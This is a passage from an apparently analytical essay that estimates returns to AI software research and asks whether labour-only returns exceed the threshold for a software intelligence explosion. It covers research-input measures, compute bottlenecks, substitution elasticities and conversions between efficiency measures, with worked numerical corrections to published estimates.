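Forethought works around this by choosing r and p independently in its simulation and calculating β from them. If r is 1.2, for instance, β is 0.125 when p is 0.15 and 0.5 when p is 0.6. This is reasonable when the evidence is mainly about r, but p then depends on judgement rather than the same historical data.

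Ho and Whitfill used the one-growth-rate method again in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, with counts of papers as the research input. Their central estimates of r are above 1 for image recognition, reinforcement learning and language models, and highest for language models. They call the fitted values of λ above 1 unrealistic and attribute them to a lack of data, but hope that the ratio is still reasonably accurate.

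That hope depends on software having improved at a constant rate, which their method assumes. Ho and Whitfill consider the evidence for a constant rate weak, and suggest that progress may have sped up with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. A single average growth rate cannot show whether progress sped up, or whether extra research was the cause.

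## What counts as research effort: people, papers, spending or computing power?

Suppose some software becomes eight times as good over five years, while the number of researchers doubles, the number of papers rises fourfold and spending rises sixteenfold. The software's quality has doubled three times, so the estimated return is 3 per doubling of researchers, 1.5 per doubling of papers and 0.75 per doubling of spending. The same progress gives a lower estimated return when research effort is measured by an input that grew faster.

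An incomplete measure can still give the right answer. A count that always misses half the researchers grows at the same rate as the true number, and r depends only on growth. Errors arise when the measure grows faster or slower than the real research effort. For growth-ratio estimates, converting from one measure to another is simple:

return to B = return to A × (growth rate of A ÷ growth rate of B)

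In the example, the number of researchers doubled once while spending doubled four times, so a return of 3 measured against researchers becomes 3 × 1/4, or 0.75, measured against spending.

Choosing between the measures is harder. Erdil and colleagues would ideally keep whichever measure makes the Jones law fit best. At a minimum, the law should fit better with the measure than with λ set to zero, which amounts to ignoring research input. They report that often no available measure passes this test, so researchers have to rely on judgement.

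### Authors, papers and tests

Erdil and colleagues counted authors using OpenAlex, a database that labels academic papers by topic. For image recognition, they required papers to have both the "computer vision" and "deep learning" labels. Multiplying each software doubling time by the growth ratio gives the time it took the number of authors to double.

| Software | Efficiency doubled every | Authors doubled every | Growth ratio |
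|---|---|---|---|
| Image recognition | 9 months | 13 months | 1.45 |
| Reinforcement learning | 11 months | 18 months | 1.66 |
| SAT solvers | 2 years | 8.3 years | 4.17 |
| Linear programming | 6.3 years | 9.5 years | 1.51 |

SAT solvers have by far the highest return, although they improved much more slowly than image recognition, because the number of authors grew so little. The database label covers all research on the satisfiability problem, including work by theorists who aren't trying to build faster solvers. If the number of people building solvers had doubled every four years, the growth ratio would be about 2.

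Ho and Whitfill counted papers instead of authors, because more productive researchers tend to publish more. But a paper count also rises when people divide the same work into more papers. In a field where the number of authors doubles every two years and each author publishes 10% more papers every year, the estimated return to research effort is 22% lower if effort is measured by papers instead of authors.

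Both counts leave out people who train models without publishing anything. If companies hire many researchers and keep their results secret, real effort grows faster than the published record, and the estimated return is too high. With patents, a change in the law can also alter the number of filings without any change in research. Erdil and colleagues note that this would make progress look unresponsive to effort and push the estimate of λ towards zero.

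The number of tests run on Stockfish is a more direct measure of research effort. Each test combines a programmer's idea with the computing time needed to try it. The return of 0.82 therefore applies to tests, and the return to ideas or computing time alone could differ. If later tests each took more computing time, because small improvements are harder to detect, then total computing time grew faster than the number of tests and the return to it is below 0.82.

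### Narrow and broad counts

The two labels for image recognition define a narrow field that was tiny at the start, and its number of authors grew about 600-fold in ten years. A count of everyone working on computer vision would have started from a larger base and probably grown much less. If that count had grown by a hypothetical factor of 16, the growth ratio would be 3.3 instead of 1.45.

Erdil and colleagues describe the same choice in chess, where one could count the people working on the leading engines or everyone in the world working on game-playing programs. The narrow count misses ideas from outside those teams, while the broad count includes a lot of work that never affects the best engines. The choice matters most in young fields, where the narrow count can grow far faster than the broad one.

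For some technologies, nobody has found a satisfactory way to count research effort. Bloom and colleagues wanted to include the falling price of light in their study of research productivity, since economists have good long-run data on it. They gave up because many kinds of research had lowered the price, including work on electric generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs, and they did not know how to add it all up. Erdil and colleagues cite critics who argue that some of the study's results, especially those on computer chips, change under other reasonable measures of research input.

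### Converting spending into researchers

Spending data are often easier to find than counts of researchers, but a dollar buys less research time when pay rises. Bloom and colleagues therefore divide spending by a wage. For the American economy, they divide total investment in intellectual property by the average earnings of men with at least four years of college. The resulting number of "effective researchers" grew by 5.15% a year, and the economy-wide return of 0.27 was calculated using that growth rate.

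The following example shows the effect of dividing by two different wages. It uses invented figures for a field in which software becomes four times as good over five years.

| | Year 0 | Year 5 | Doublings | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on research staff | $100 million | $400 million | 2 | 1.0 |
| Pay of a researcher in the field | $200,000 | $400,000 | 1 | – |
| Spending ÷ researcher's pay | 500 | 1,000 | 1 | 2.0 |
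| Pay of an average graduate | $80,000 | $100,000 | 0.3 | – |
| Spending ÷ graduate's pay | 1,250 | 4,000 | 1.7 | 1.2 |

Half of the growth in spending went to higher pay, so the return to spending is half the return to people. The return to people is g_A/(g_S − g_W), where g_S is the growth rate of spending and g_W is the growth rate of pay. The same reasoning applies to Forethought's returns for computer hardware, which are measured per doubling of spending and would be higher per doubling of researchers.

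The choice of wage determines how highly paid researchers are counted. Dividing research spending by the average graduate's pay counts someone who earns four times that amount as four researchers. This makes sense if the field has attracted more capable people and pays them accordingly. But if companies are merely outbidding each other for the same few experts, research effort has not increased, and dividing by the average graduate's pay would overstate the growth in effective researchers and understate the return. Only dividing by the researchers' own pay removes this effect.

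Even an accurate headcount can overstate growth in research effort, because the last people to join an expanding field may be less productive than those already in it. Erdil and colleagues take this point from the economists Ekerdt and Wu. They also note that a college graduate in 1949 was very different from one in 2015, so the wage used to convert spending does not refer to the same kind of worker throughout.

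Another difficulty is that AI companies spend most of their research budgets on computing power, which gets cheaper over time while researchers get more expensive. Dividing the whole budget by a wage would therefore understate the growth in computing power, so staff and computing power need separate measures.

### Two estimates for language models

Ho and Whitfill estimated the return for language models with two measures of input. The first was the number of papers labelled both "natural language processing" and "deep learning". With this measure, the entire 90% interval for r was above 1.

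The second version uses data from OpenAI from after it released ChatGPT in November 2022. Ho and Whitfill give growth in logs per year, where growth of g means multiplying by e^g each year. Software efficiency grew by 1.1 logs a year, which means it tripled each year. Spending on computing power grew by 1.3 logs a year and the number of staff by 0.85.

Ho and Whitfill combine the two inputs by taking a weighted average of their growth rates. They give computing power a weight of 0.67 and staff a weight of 0.33, so research input grew by 0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85, or 1.15 logs a year. Dividing software growth by the growth in each measure of input gives three estimates of the returns.

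| Research input | Growth in logs per year | Yearly multiple | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff alone | 0.85 | 2.3 | 1.3 |
| Computing power alone | 1.3 | 3.7 | 0.85 |
| Weighted mix | 1.15 | 3.2 | 0.96 |

The 1.3 is calculated as if all the progress came from staff. Computing power was growing too, so the 1.3 doesn't estimate what would happen if OpenAI doubled only its staff. The 0.85 is likewise calculated as if all the progress came from computing power. Only the mix is meant to measure the total-input return, and Ho and Whitfill cut it to about a third for the case where computing power stops growing.

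The mixed return of 0.96 lies below the entire 90% interval from the paper count. That interval includes uncertainty about λ and β, but not about whether papers track research effort. With software tripling every year, the growth ratio would fall to 1 only if the number of papers tripled every year too, which would be extraordinary for an academic field. Measuring effort by papers therefore made a return above 1 very likely from the start.

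Nor does 0.96 show that the return is below 1, because small corrections to the inputs move it across the threshold:

- Ho and Whitfill measured computing power by what OpenAI spent on it. If a dollar bought 30% more computing power each year, the real input grew by about 1.56 logs and the mixed return would be 0.83.
- OpenAI's staff includes people who do no research. If research staff grew by only 0.6 logs a year, the mixed return would be 1.03.

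Company data also leave out research done elsewhere. Almost all language models use the transformer architecture, which relies on residual connections, links that let information skip over layers of the network. Ho and Whitfill point out that residual connections draw heavily on computer vision research, so neither a count of language papers nor OpenAI's payroll would include the effort behind them. They expect academic staff and computing power grew more slowly than at the leading companies. If so, including them would slow the growth of measured input and raise the estimated return.

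Suppose, for example, that outside research grows by 0.3 logs a year and that, to account for spillovers, it is given a quarter of the weight in total input. Total input then grows by 0.94 logs a year, and the estimated return to doubling research everywhere rises from 0.96 to 1.17. A company that doubled only its own research would get three quarters of that return, or 0.88, which is less than the 0.96 estimated when outside research is ignored.

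It is hard to say how much weight outside research should get. Ho and Whitfill mention that ideas from academia may be less useful than they appear, because nobody knows whether those ideas will work at the scale of the largest models. Ho and Whitfill also lack data on how much computing power academic researchers used.

### Where the weight on computing power comes from

The weight of 0.67 comes from budgets. Suppose research input has the form L^α C^(1−α), where L is staff and C is computing power. A company that wants the most research for its money should buy computing power until another dollar spent on it adds as much research as another dollar spent on staff. At that point, computing power's share of the budget equals its exponent, 1 − α.

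OpenAI budgeted $700 million for salaries and $1 billion for research computing in 2024, so computing made up 59% of the total. Ho and Whitfill also made a more detailed calculation, which counted only research staff, added their company stock and included a broader range of research spending. This gave computing a share of about 75%, and they used the average of the two figures.

The mixed return is 0.99 with a weight of 59% and 0.93 with a weight of 75%. It reaches 1 at a weight of 56%, the weight the simple calculation would have given if salaries had been $800 million.

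The method assumes that companies can buy as much of each input as they want at the going price. If OpenAI wanted more chips than suppliers could deliver, the true weight on computing power is higher than its share of the budget. If OpenAI could not hire enough skilled researchers at any reasonable salary, the true weight on computing power would be lower than that share.

The formula also requires computing power's share of the budget to stay constant, which seems unlikely here. Spending on computing power grew 57% a year faster than the number of staff, so the share would have been stable only if average pay had also risen by 57% a year. If pay had not risen at all, a share of 59% in 2024 would imply 37% in 2022, and using that lower share as the weight gives a return of 1.08. Pay did rise, so the 2022 share was probably between 37% and 59%, but a single weight for the whole period can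 only be a rough average.

### Research labour that no headcount includes

All of these measures assume that people do the research. This was a reasonable approximation for the years that Ho and Whitfill studied. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that at the start of 2026, the company's median researcher still made only modest use of coding agents, which are AI systems that write and run code by themselves. Before June, the agents ran for fewer total hours than people worked. By mid-August, they ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every human workday.

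A headcount leaves out agents' labour, so it understates the growth of research input and makes the estimated return too high. The size of the error depends on how much an hour of agent time is worth. The growth rates in the table come from Ho and Whitfill's data, and the assumption is that agents go from doing nothing to working 3.1 days per human workday within a single year.

| Value of an agent hour, in human hours | Total labour, relative to human labour | Return to labour alone | Return to the mix |
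|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 0.96 |
| 0.1 | 1.3 | 0.98 | 0.89 |
| 0.5 | 2.6 | 0.62 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 4.1 | 0.49 | 0.68 |

Even if an agent hour is worth only six minutes of a researcher's time, the return to labour falls below 1. The return to the mix changes less, because labour has only a third of the weight.

However, the lower rows would be unreliable estimates of r, because a growth ratio comes out too low just after research input jumps. A headcount would overestimate r, while a growth ratio that fully included the new labour would underestimate it. Fitting the Jones law to a detailed history of total labour would avoid both errors, but nobody has published such a history.

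Faster progress makes the headcount error worse. METR, which evaluates AI systems, estimates in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that capabilities at Anthropic are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. Mowshowitz's summary of the findings, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), reports that AI's own contribution to research probably accounts for most of the acceleration. METR had extensive access to the company, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the estimate in detail.

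If the growth of software efficiency has also doubled while staff still grows by 0.85 logs a year, the estimated return to staff alone would rise from 1.3 to 2.6. This would happen even if research were no easier or harder than before, because the agents' work is counted as the staff's.

It's not clear how much extra labour would explain a doubling of the pace. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* contains a guess that it would take the equivalent of every employee working about five times as fast. Anthropic had estimated that it would take roughly ten times the productivity gain it observed, or about a fortyfold gain if its staff were four times as productive. These figures differ by a factor of eight, so an estimate of r based on either would depend on which one was used.

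#### Possible replacements for headcount

AI companies have started to publish figures on the work that agents do, but none of these figures measures labour in a form that could be used directly in the Jones law. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September 2026, proposes tracking the share of AI research and development that AI performs. By this measure, its model Claude led 26% of the work in August, compared with less than 1% in February. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that Anthropic listed about 15,000 tasks from internal records and had Claude models research and rate how far AI had automated them.

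The 26% is a share of tasks, not of hours worked. If it did represent hours that people used to work, and AI freed all of them, staff would have 35% more time for each remaining task. Labour would then have grown by 1.15 log units over the year instead of 0.85, and the return to labour alone would fall from 1.3 to 0.96. Counting the time people still spend supervising the work that Claude leads would lower the 35%, while counting Claude's help with most of the other tasks would raise it.

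*Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (OpenAI, 2026) counts agent use as an input to research and compares its cost with that of human labour. In September, OpenAI reported that its median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day by mid-August, at the prices it charges outside developers. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the heaviest users reach $23,000 a day.

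Treating this spending as labour would cause a much larger error than ignoring it. Emberson, in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, estimated the recent growth rate from the same kind of data. At one doubling a month, usage grows about 4,000-fold in a year, or 8.3 logs. Dividing software growth of 1.1 logs by 8.3 would give a return of 0.13. *The Shift to Agentic AI*, by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, found similarly rapid growth in tokens, the chunks of text that models read and write. The median OpenAI researcher generated more than 50 times as many in June 2026 as in November 2025.

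Research labour has certainly not grown nearly as fast as token use. Agents use tokens on attempts that fail, and in October they completed, without help, only 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. People also give them jobs that were not worth doing when a person had to do them. Growth in headcount is therefore a lower limit on the growth of research labour, and growth in token use is an upper limit, but the two are too far apart to give a useful range for r.

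Agents also make it harder to separate labour from computing power in company budgets. Suppose a company spends $1 billion on staff and $2 billion on computing power, of which $500 million pays for running agents. The budget method would give computing power a weight of 67%. But the agents do researchers' work, so spending on labour is really $1.5 billion, and the weight on computing power for experiments is only 50%. As agents take over more of the work, labour will shrink as a share of research spending in a company's accounts, even if its real share is growing.

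## Which return applies when computing hardware stops growing?

Past gains in AI software came while companies were adding both staff and computing power. In a software intelligence explosion, research labour would keep growing but computing power would not. Part of past progress came from running more experiments each year, and that part would stop. The relevant return is therefore the return when only labour grows.

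### Deriving the labour-only return

Economists call L^α C^(1−α), the formula that combines labour and computing power with a labour share of α, the Cobb-Douglas function. Doubling both inputs doubles research input. Doubling labour alone multiplies it by 2^α, which is 1.26 if α is 1/3 and 1.41 if α is 1/2. Putting the function into the Jones law in place of I gives

(dA/dt)/A = θ A^(−β) L^(αλ) C^((1−α)λ)

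If computing hardware C is fixed and research labour L is proportional to the software level A, the growth rate of software is proportional to A^(αλ−β), so it rises only if αλ/β is above 1. The total-input return λ/β must therefore exceed 1/α, which is 2 if labour's weight α is a half and 3 if it is a third.

When software, labour and computing power all grow steadily, β·g_A equals λ times the growth rate of research input. This gives a formula for the labour-only return:

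αλ/β = α·g_A / (α·g_L + (1 − α)·g_C)

The table applies the formula to the OpenAI growth rates from the discussion of research inputs: 1.1 logs a year for software, 0.85 for staff and 1.3 for computing power.

| Labour share α | Total-input return λ/β | Labour-only return αλ/β |
|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 0.93 | 0.23 |
| 1/3 | 0.96 | 0.32 |
| 1/2 | 1.02 | 0.51 |
| 3/4 | 1.14 | 0.86 |
| 1 | 1.29 | 1.29 |

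The labour share has little effect on the total-input return but a large effect on the labour-only return, which exceeds 1 only if the labour share is at least 84%. Computing power made up more than half of OpenAI's research budget, so a labour share that high looks unlikely.

The bottom row is the ratio based on staff alone. Multiplying such a ratio by labour's share of the growth in research input converts it into a labour-only return. With α at 1/3, labour contributed 0.28 of the 1.15 logs, or about a quarter, so 1.29 falls to 0.32. With α at 1/2, labour contributed 40%, so 1.29 falls to 0.51.

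### Correcting published estimates

Ho and Whitfill used a labour share of about a third and concluded that all their estimates of λ/β should be divided by three, which brings them below 1. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* lists their central estimates from paper counts, which include 1.26 for image recognition and 1.89 for language models. Dividing by three reduces these to 0.42 and 0.63. The top of the range for language models falls from 3.21 to 1.07, so a small chance of acceleration remains.

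Dividing by three is right if the number of papers grows in step with total research input, including computing power. If the number of papers grows in step with the workforce instead, the divisor should be larger wherever computing power grew faster than the workforce. With OpenAI's growth rates, the divisor would be four, which would reduce 1.89 to 0.47.

Chan and colleagues project a tenfold rise in the pace of progress. They find the evidence for a bottleneck in computing power mixed and leave the bottleneck out of their projection. The correction turns the projected rise into a slowdown. With the same λ and β but a labour share of 1/3, each doubling of software takes 46% longer than the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, the second takes 6.6.

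*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* gives a more recent staff-based ratio of 1.07, which is efficiency growth of 0.92 logs a year divided by staff growth of 0.86. Its model uses computing power to run AI researchers but not to run their experiments, which the paper acknowledges as a major limitation. If computing power for experiments grew by 1.3 logs a year, the labour-only return is 0.27 with a labour share of 1/3 and 0.43 with a share of 1/2.

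The model's second condition concerns how quickly AI takes over tasks that only people can do. The return for this condition must also exceed 1, and the same correction lowers its central value from 3.45 to 0.86 with a labour share of 1/3, or to 1.37 with a share of 1/2. Both conditions hold in 49% of cases in the paper's simulations, but that figure is based on the assumption that a lack of experiments never holds research back.

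### Greenblatt's estimate

In early 2025, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, made a rough estimate for language models. Greenblatt assumed that software was improving about 3.5-fold a year while computing power grew fourfold. The research workforce, adjusted for quality, was doubling each year, but some of its work was duplicated. To account for the duplication, Greenblatt raised 2 to the power 0.7, which gives labour growth of 1.6-fold a year.

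Greenblatt estimated the weight on computing power from guesses and some informal polling, which suggested that researchers with a tenth of the computing power would work about 2.5 times more slowly. Since 10^0.4 is about 2.5, Greenblatt gave computing power a weight of 0.4 and labour a weight of 0.6.

Greenblatt then looked for a constant that would turn a year's growth in inputs into a year's growth in software:

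3.5 = constant × 4^0.4 × 1.6^0.6

Greenblatt multiplied the constant, 1.52, by 2^0.6 and concluded that doubling labour would make progress 2.3 times as fast. This multiple is above the threshold of 2, so software progress seemed likely to accelerate. The corresponding r would be 1.2.

A commenter called "deep" pointed out that the constant depends on the length of the period. The same trends measured over six months would give 1.9 instead of 2.3, and over two years they would give 3.5. The choice of period therefore determines whether the result is above or below 2. A ratio of growth rates avoids this problem because the length of the period cancels out.

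| Quantity | Yearly multiple | Growth in logs per year |
|---|---|---|
| Software | 3.5 | 1.25 |
| Computing power | 4 | 1.39 |
| Labour | 1.6 | 0.47 |
| Research input (0.4 and 0.6 weights) | 2.3 | 0.84 |

Dividing software growth of 1.25 by total input growth of 0.84 gives a total-input return of 1.5. Multiplying that by the labour share of 0.6 gives a labour-only return of 0.90, just below the threshold. If software improves fourfold a year instead of 3.5-fold, the labour-only return is 0.99. Dividing software growth by labour growth alone would have given 2.7.

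Greenblatt accepted the correction but changed another assumption. The calculation had assumed that doubling training efficiency doubles the research labour AI can supply. After reading a comment by Tom Davidson of Forethought, Greenblatt thought it would roughly quadruple that labour, because more efficient training also produces more capable models. Software, measured by the labour it provides, then grows twice as fast, so the return rises from 0.90 to 1.8.

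The labour share matters just as much. If cutting computing power to a tenth would make researchers four times slower, computing power should have a weight of 0.6. The return would then be 0.49, or 0.98 with Greenblatt's new assumption about labour. With Ho and Whitfill's labour share of a third, the corresponding returns are 0.39 and 0.77.

The return of 0.90 also depends on better software making AI researchers faster. If it increases their number instead, they duplicate some of each other's work, just as human researchers do. Each doubling of their number then counts as only 0.7 doublings of labour, and the return falls to 0.63.

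### When extra thinking cannot replace experiments

With the Cobb-Douglas function, enough extra labour can make up for any shortage of computing power. Economists use a more general function in which the elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace the other. If labour becomes 1% more expensive relative to computing power, a cost-minimising company increases its computing power per worker by σ percent. Cobb-Douglas is the case where σ is 1. The two inputs are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1.

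The table shows how much research input grows when labour grows and computing power stays fixed. Both inputs have equal weight at the start.

| Growth in labour | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 1.8-fold | 3.2-fold | 4.3-fold |
| 100-fold | 1.98-fold | 10-fold | 30-fold |
| 1,000,000-fold | 2.0-fold | 1,000-fold | 250,000-fold |

If σ is 0.5, research input can never more than double, however many AI researchers there are. If σ is 2, it eventually grows almost in proportion to labour, so fixed computing power hardly matters. The long-run condition for acceleration is therefore different in each case:

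- If σ is above 1, λ/β must exceed 1.
- If σ equals 1, αλ/β must exceed 1.
- If σ is below 1, β must be negative, meaning that improvements get easier to find as software gets better.

Whitfill and Wu (2025) derive these conditions in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* and consider a negative β fairly implausible. With a negative β, a constant number of human researchers could cause an explosion. If β is positive, no value of λ/β can produce lasting acceleration when labour and computing power are complements.

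Progress could still accelerate for a while. If λ/β is 3 and the inputs start with equal weight, progress accelerates until labour has grown 512-fold when σ is 0.9, but only until labour has doubled when σ is 0.5.

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They compared computing power per employee with the price of labour relative to computing power. If companies minimise their costs, the strength of this relationship gives σ.

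Their first version counts raw computing power and gives a σ of 2.58. Computing power became much cheaper relative to wages, and companies responded by spending a larger share of their money on it, as they would if it could replace labour.

The second version counts the experiments that a company could run on models nearly as large as its largest. These experiments became more expensive relative to wages because the largest models kept growing. Companies still devoted a larger share of spending to them, as they would if researchers could not do without them. The estimate of σ is −0.10. The model does not allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from 0, the value at which extra labour is useless without extra experiments.

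The data cannot settle which version is right. If raw computing power were the correct measure, accounting for the size of training runs should not change the estimate of σ, but it does, drastically. This favours the second version, but that version has worse data. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed that it was always a third of training computing, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. The number of large experiments is therefore constant by assumption, and they warn that the resulting estimate could be badly wrong.

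The second estimate also oddly implies that software improvements were not getting harder to find. If the number of large experiments was constant and labour could not replace them, research input did not grow, so steady software progress would require a β of 0. It seems more likely that the number of useful experiments grew, or that researchers found ways to manage with fewer large ones.

### Could experiments become cheaper?

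One objection to the threefold cut is that extra computing power may have contributed less to past progress than its growth rate suggests. If only experiments near the size of the largest models matter, and those models grew as fast as research computing, the number of useful experiments stayed the same. The growth rate of experiments, which is zero, then replaces g_C in the conversion formula. The labour share cancels out, and the labour-only return is g_A/g_L, or 1.3 with the OpenAI figures. Forethought uses part of this argument to justify a smaller adjustment for computing power than Ho and Whitfill's.

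But this result requires σ to be 1. If progress depends on large experiments that labour cannot replace, as in Whitfill and Wu's second estimate, a return of 1.3 would not lead to lasting acceleration.

Better software could also reduce the computing power each experiment needs. If training and running models takes half as much computing power, the same chips can support twice as many AI researchers and twice as many experiments. Both inputs then double, so the total-input return applies and the threshold for λ/β is 1 again, even if σ is below 1. If the computing power needed per experiment falls more slowly than that needed per AI researcher, and the two inputs are complements, the threshold is higher. For example, if each doubling of software allows only half a doubling of experiments, λ/β has to exceed 2.

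This argument makes less difference to estimates based on past growth than it might seem, because software presumably also reduced the compute needed per experiment in the past. If so, the true growth in experiments was g_C + g_A, which lowers the estimate of λ/β. With the OpenAI figures and a labour share of 1/3, research input grew by 1.88 logs a year instead of 1.15, so λ/β is 0.58, which is higher than the labour-only return of 0.32 but still below 1. Greenblatt's corrected figure rises only from 0.90 to 0.94.

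With the Cobb-Douglas function, the two effects always cancel at the threshold. Acceleration requires α·g_A to exceed α·g_L + (1 − α)·g_C, whether or not software reduces the compute each experiment needs. Such reductions can raise an estimate above 1 only if compute per experiment falls faster than it did in the past.

A company usually uses more efficient training to build a better model, and an experiment at the new frontier takes as much computing power as before. If it instead held the capability of its largest models constant for a while, each gain in efficiency would reduce the computing power needed for a frontier experiment. The company could use the freed computing power to run more experiments and more AI researchers, then return to training larger models later.

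Small experiments could also replace large ones. If researchers can predict the result of a full training run from one that uses a thousandth of the computing power, they can run a thousand times as many experiments. But Whitfill and Wu point out that a fixed advantage of this kind does not affect the conditions for an explosion. To affect them, the method has to keep improving, so that AI researchers can learn from ever smaller runs. Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already extrapolate from very small scales, and think that more research could plausibly improve these methods.

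According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Gundlach and colleagues studied improvements that together made training about 6,900 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Changes whose benefits depend on scale account for a factor of 2,700, and the rest account for a factor of only about 2.6. Small experiments might have missed many of the scale-dependent gains, although measuring a benefit at several small sizes can sometimes show that it grows with scale.

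Whitfill and Cunningham (2026) do not find the evidence overwhelming for any of the proposed bottlenecks, including experiments, data and training compute, and they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Much of the evidence for a bottleneck in experiments comes from Whitfill's own work with Ho and with Wu, so his caution indicates that those results are tentative.

### Adding hardware, other research and income

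The feedback considered so far runs only from software to research labour. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) provides a general way to include other feedback loops, by multiplying the elasticities along each loop and adding the results. Growth accelerates only if a 1% rise in A increases dA/dt by more than 1% across all loops.

When hardware is fixed, existing software feeds back into further improvement in two ways. It affects how difficult that improvement is, which contributes 1 − β, and it supplies research labour, which contributes αλ. These sum to more than 1 when αλ exceeds β, which is the labour-only condition again.

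Cunningham and colleagues also roughly calibrated their model using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. They found that a one-point rise in the index would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive for progress to sustain its own acceleration. Since coding agents launched, the actual gain per point has been around 9%, but it appears to be rising. Dividing 9 by 15 gives 0.6, which is roughly analogous to a labour-only return for research that AI has partly automated.

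If AI also improves computer chips, the threshold for software falls. Suppose that the computing power available for a fixed budget grows at a rate g_H. AI labour then grows at g_A + g_H, because better chips also run more AI researchers, and computing power for experiments grows at g_H. If r is the total-input return for software and h is the labour-only return for hardware research, steady growth requires

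g_A = r(α·g_A + g_H) and g_H = h(g_A + g_H)

When neither loop can accelerate growth by itself, the two together still can if r·h exceeds (1 − αr)(1 − h). With the OpenAI figures and a labour share of 1/3, h must exceed about 0.42. If cognitive labour had even a tenth of the weight in hardware research, Forethought's hardware returns of 5 to 7 would imply an h of roughly 0.5 to 0.7. A labour-only software return of 0.32 would then be compatible with explosive growth. However, the hardware estimates may be too high, and the returns could fall as chips approach physical limits.

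*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) extends the analysis to a network of research sectors and adds an economic loop, in which higher output funds more research. Growth becomes explosive when the technological and economic loops together outweigh diminishing returns, so no single sector needs a return above 1. In the paper's simulation, which uses trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and 5% of research in other sectors leads to infinite growth within six years. Tasks that are hard to automate do not change this result if automation advances fast enough.

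These wider loops take longer than software feedback. A company can use a better model in its own research almost immediately, but hardware improvements typically depend on manufacturing and construction that take years, as Chan and colleagues note. A software return below 1 is therefore stronger evidence against an explosion within months than against one over several years.

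## What exactly is being doubled: training efficiency, running cost or capability?

Suppose that over ten years, the computing power needed to train a certain kind of AI model halves ten times, while the computing power needed to run it halves five times. If research effort doubles five times in the same decade, then the same research has a return of 2 for training and 1 for running, and both figures are correct.

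### The power rule

In this example, runtime efficiency is the square root of training efficiency. More generally, suppose that an output measure B equals another measure A raised to the power k, so that each doubling of A brings k doublings of B. Putting B = A^k into the Jones law gives

(dB/dt)/B = kθ B^(−β/k) I^λ

The exponent λ stays the same, but β becomes β/k. The return λ/β therefore becomes kλ/β, which is k times as large.

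If two output measures are related by B = A^k, switching from A to B multiplies both the return and the threshold for acceleration by k. If research labour on fixed hardware grows as A^s, the return in units of A has to exceed 1/s. The same labour grows as B^(s/k), so the return in units of B has to exceed k/s. Changing the unit therefore can't turn a slowdown into an acceleration, provided that the threshold is converted too. The threshold is 1 only if each doubling of the output measure doubles research labour.

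The estimate of about 1.4 for image recognition measures training efficiency and leaves out the limits that experiments impose.

| Doubling training efficiency multiplies research labour by | Threshold for the return to training efficiency | The 1.4 expressed as a return in research labour |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 2 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.4 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 2.8 |

The top row is based on a cautious conversion from training to running cost, and the bottom row on Forethought's assumption that more efficient training also produces more capable researchers.

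### What the published estimates measure

| Output measure | Meaning of one doubling | Estimates that use it |
|---|---|---|
| Training efficiency | Training to a given performance takes half the computing power | Image recognition, language models |
| Runtime efficiency | The finished program needs half the computing power for the same result | Stockfish, SAT solvers, linear programming |
| Sample efficiency | Learning a task takes half as much practice | Reinforcement learning |
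| Research labour | Research speeds up as much as it would with twice as many copies of the AI | Forethought's 1.2 |

Epoch AI's chart mixes training, runtime and sample efficiency, so Epoch's warning about the line at r = 1 applies to reinforcement learning as well as image recognition.

Sample efficiency is the measure least related to research labour. A program that learns a game from half as many rounds, but does twice as much computing in each, has doubled its sample efficiency without saving any computing power. The estimate of about 1.6 for reinforcement learning is therefore weak evidence of how many AI researchers a given set of chips could support.

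Runtime efficiency comes closest, because halving the cost of running an AI researcher allows twice as many copies to run for the same total cost. But the programs in the table play chess or solve equations, and improving them may be easier or harder than improving an AI researcher.

Forethought uses research labour directly but has to convert other improvements into extra copies. Its median exponents are 0.3 for the number of copies and 0.5 for their thinking speed, so a doubling of speed counts as 0.5/0.3, or about 1.7, doublings of software.

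### Converting chess ratings into efficiency

Chess players and programs have Elo ratings, and the difference between two ratings predicts the result of a match. A program rated 3,000 is not twice as good as one rated 1,500 in any useful sense, so the rating cannot serve as A.

Erdil and colleagues suggest transforming the measure so that it would eventually grow exponentially if research effort did. For a rating that rises by a steady number of points a year, this means using an exponential of the rating. But exp(E/100) and exp(E/200), where E is the rating, both grow exponentially, and the first gives twice the return of the second.

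Stockfish's developers provide the missing information, a rule for how much extra computing time raises the engine's rating. Using this rule, Erdil and colleagues treat a gain of ΔE points as an efficiency gain of

exp(ΔE/143)

One doubling of efficiency therefore corresponds to 143 × ln 2, or about 99 points.

The fitted return of 0.82 depends on this conversion. If doubling computing time added only 70 points, the same rating history would contain 1.4 times as many doublings, and the return would be 1.17. The published standard error does not account for uncertainty in the conversion.

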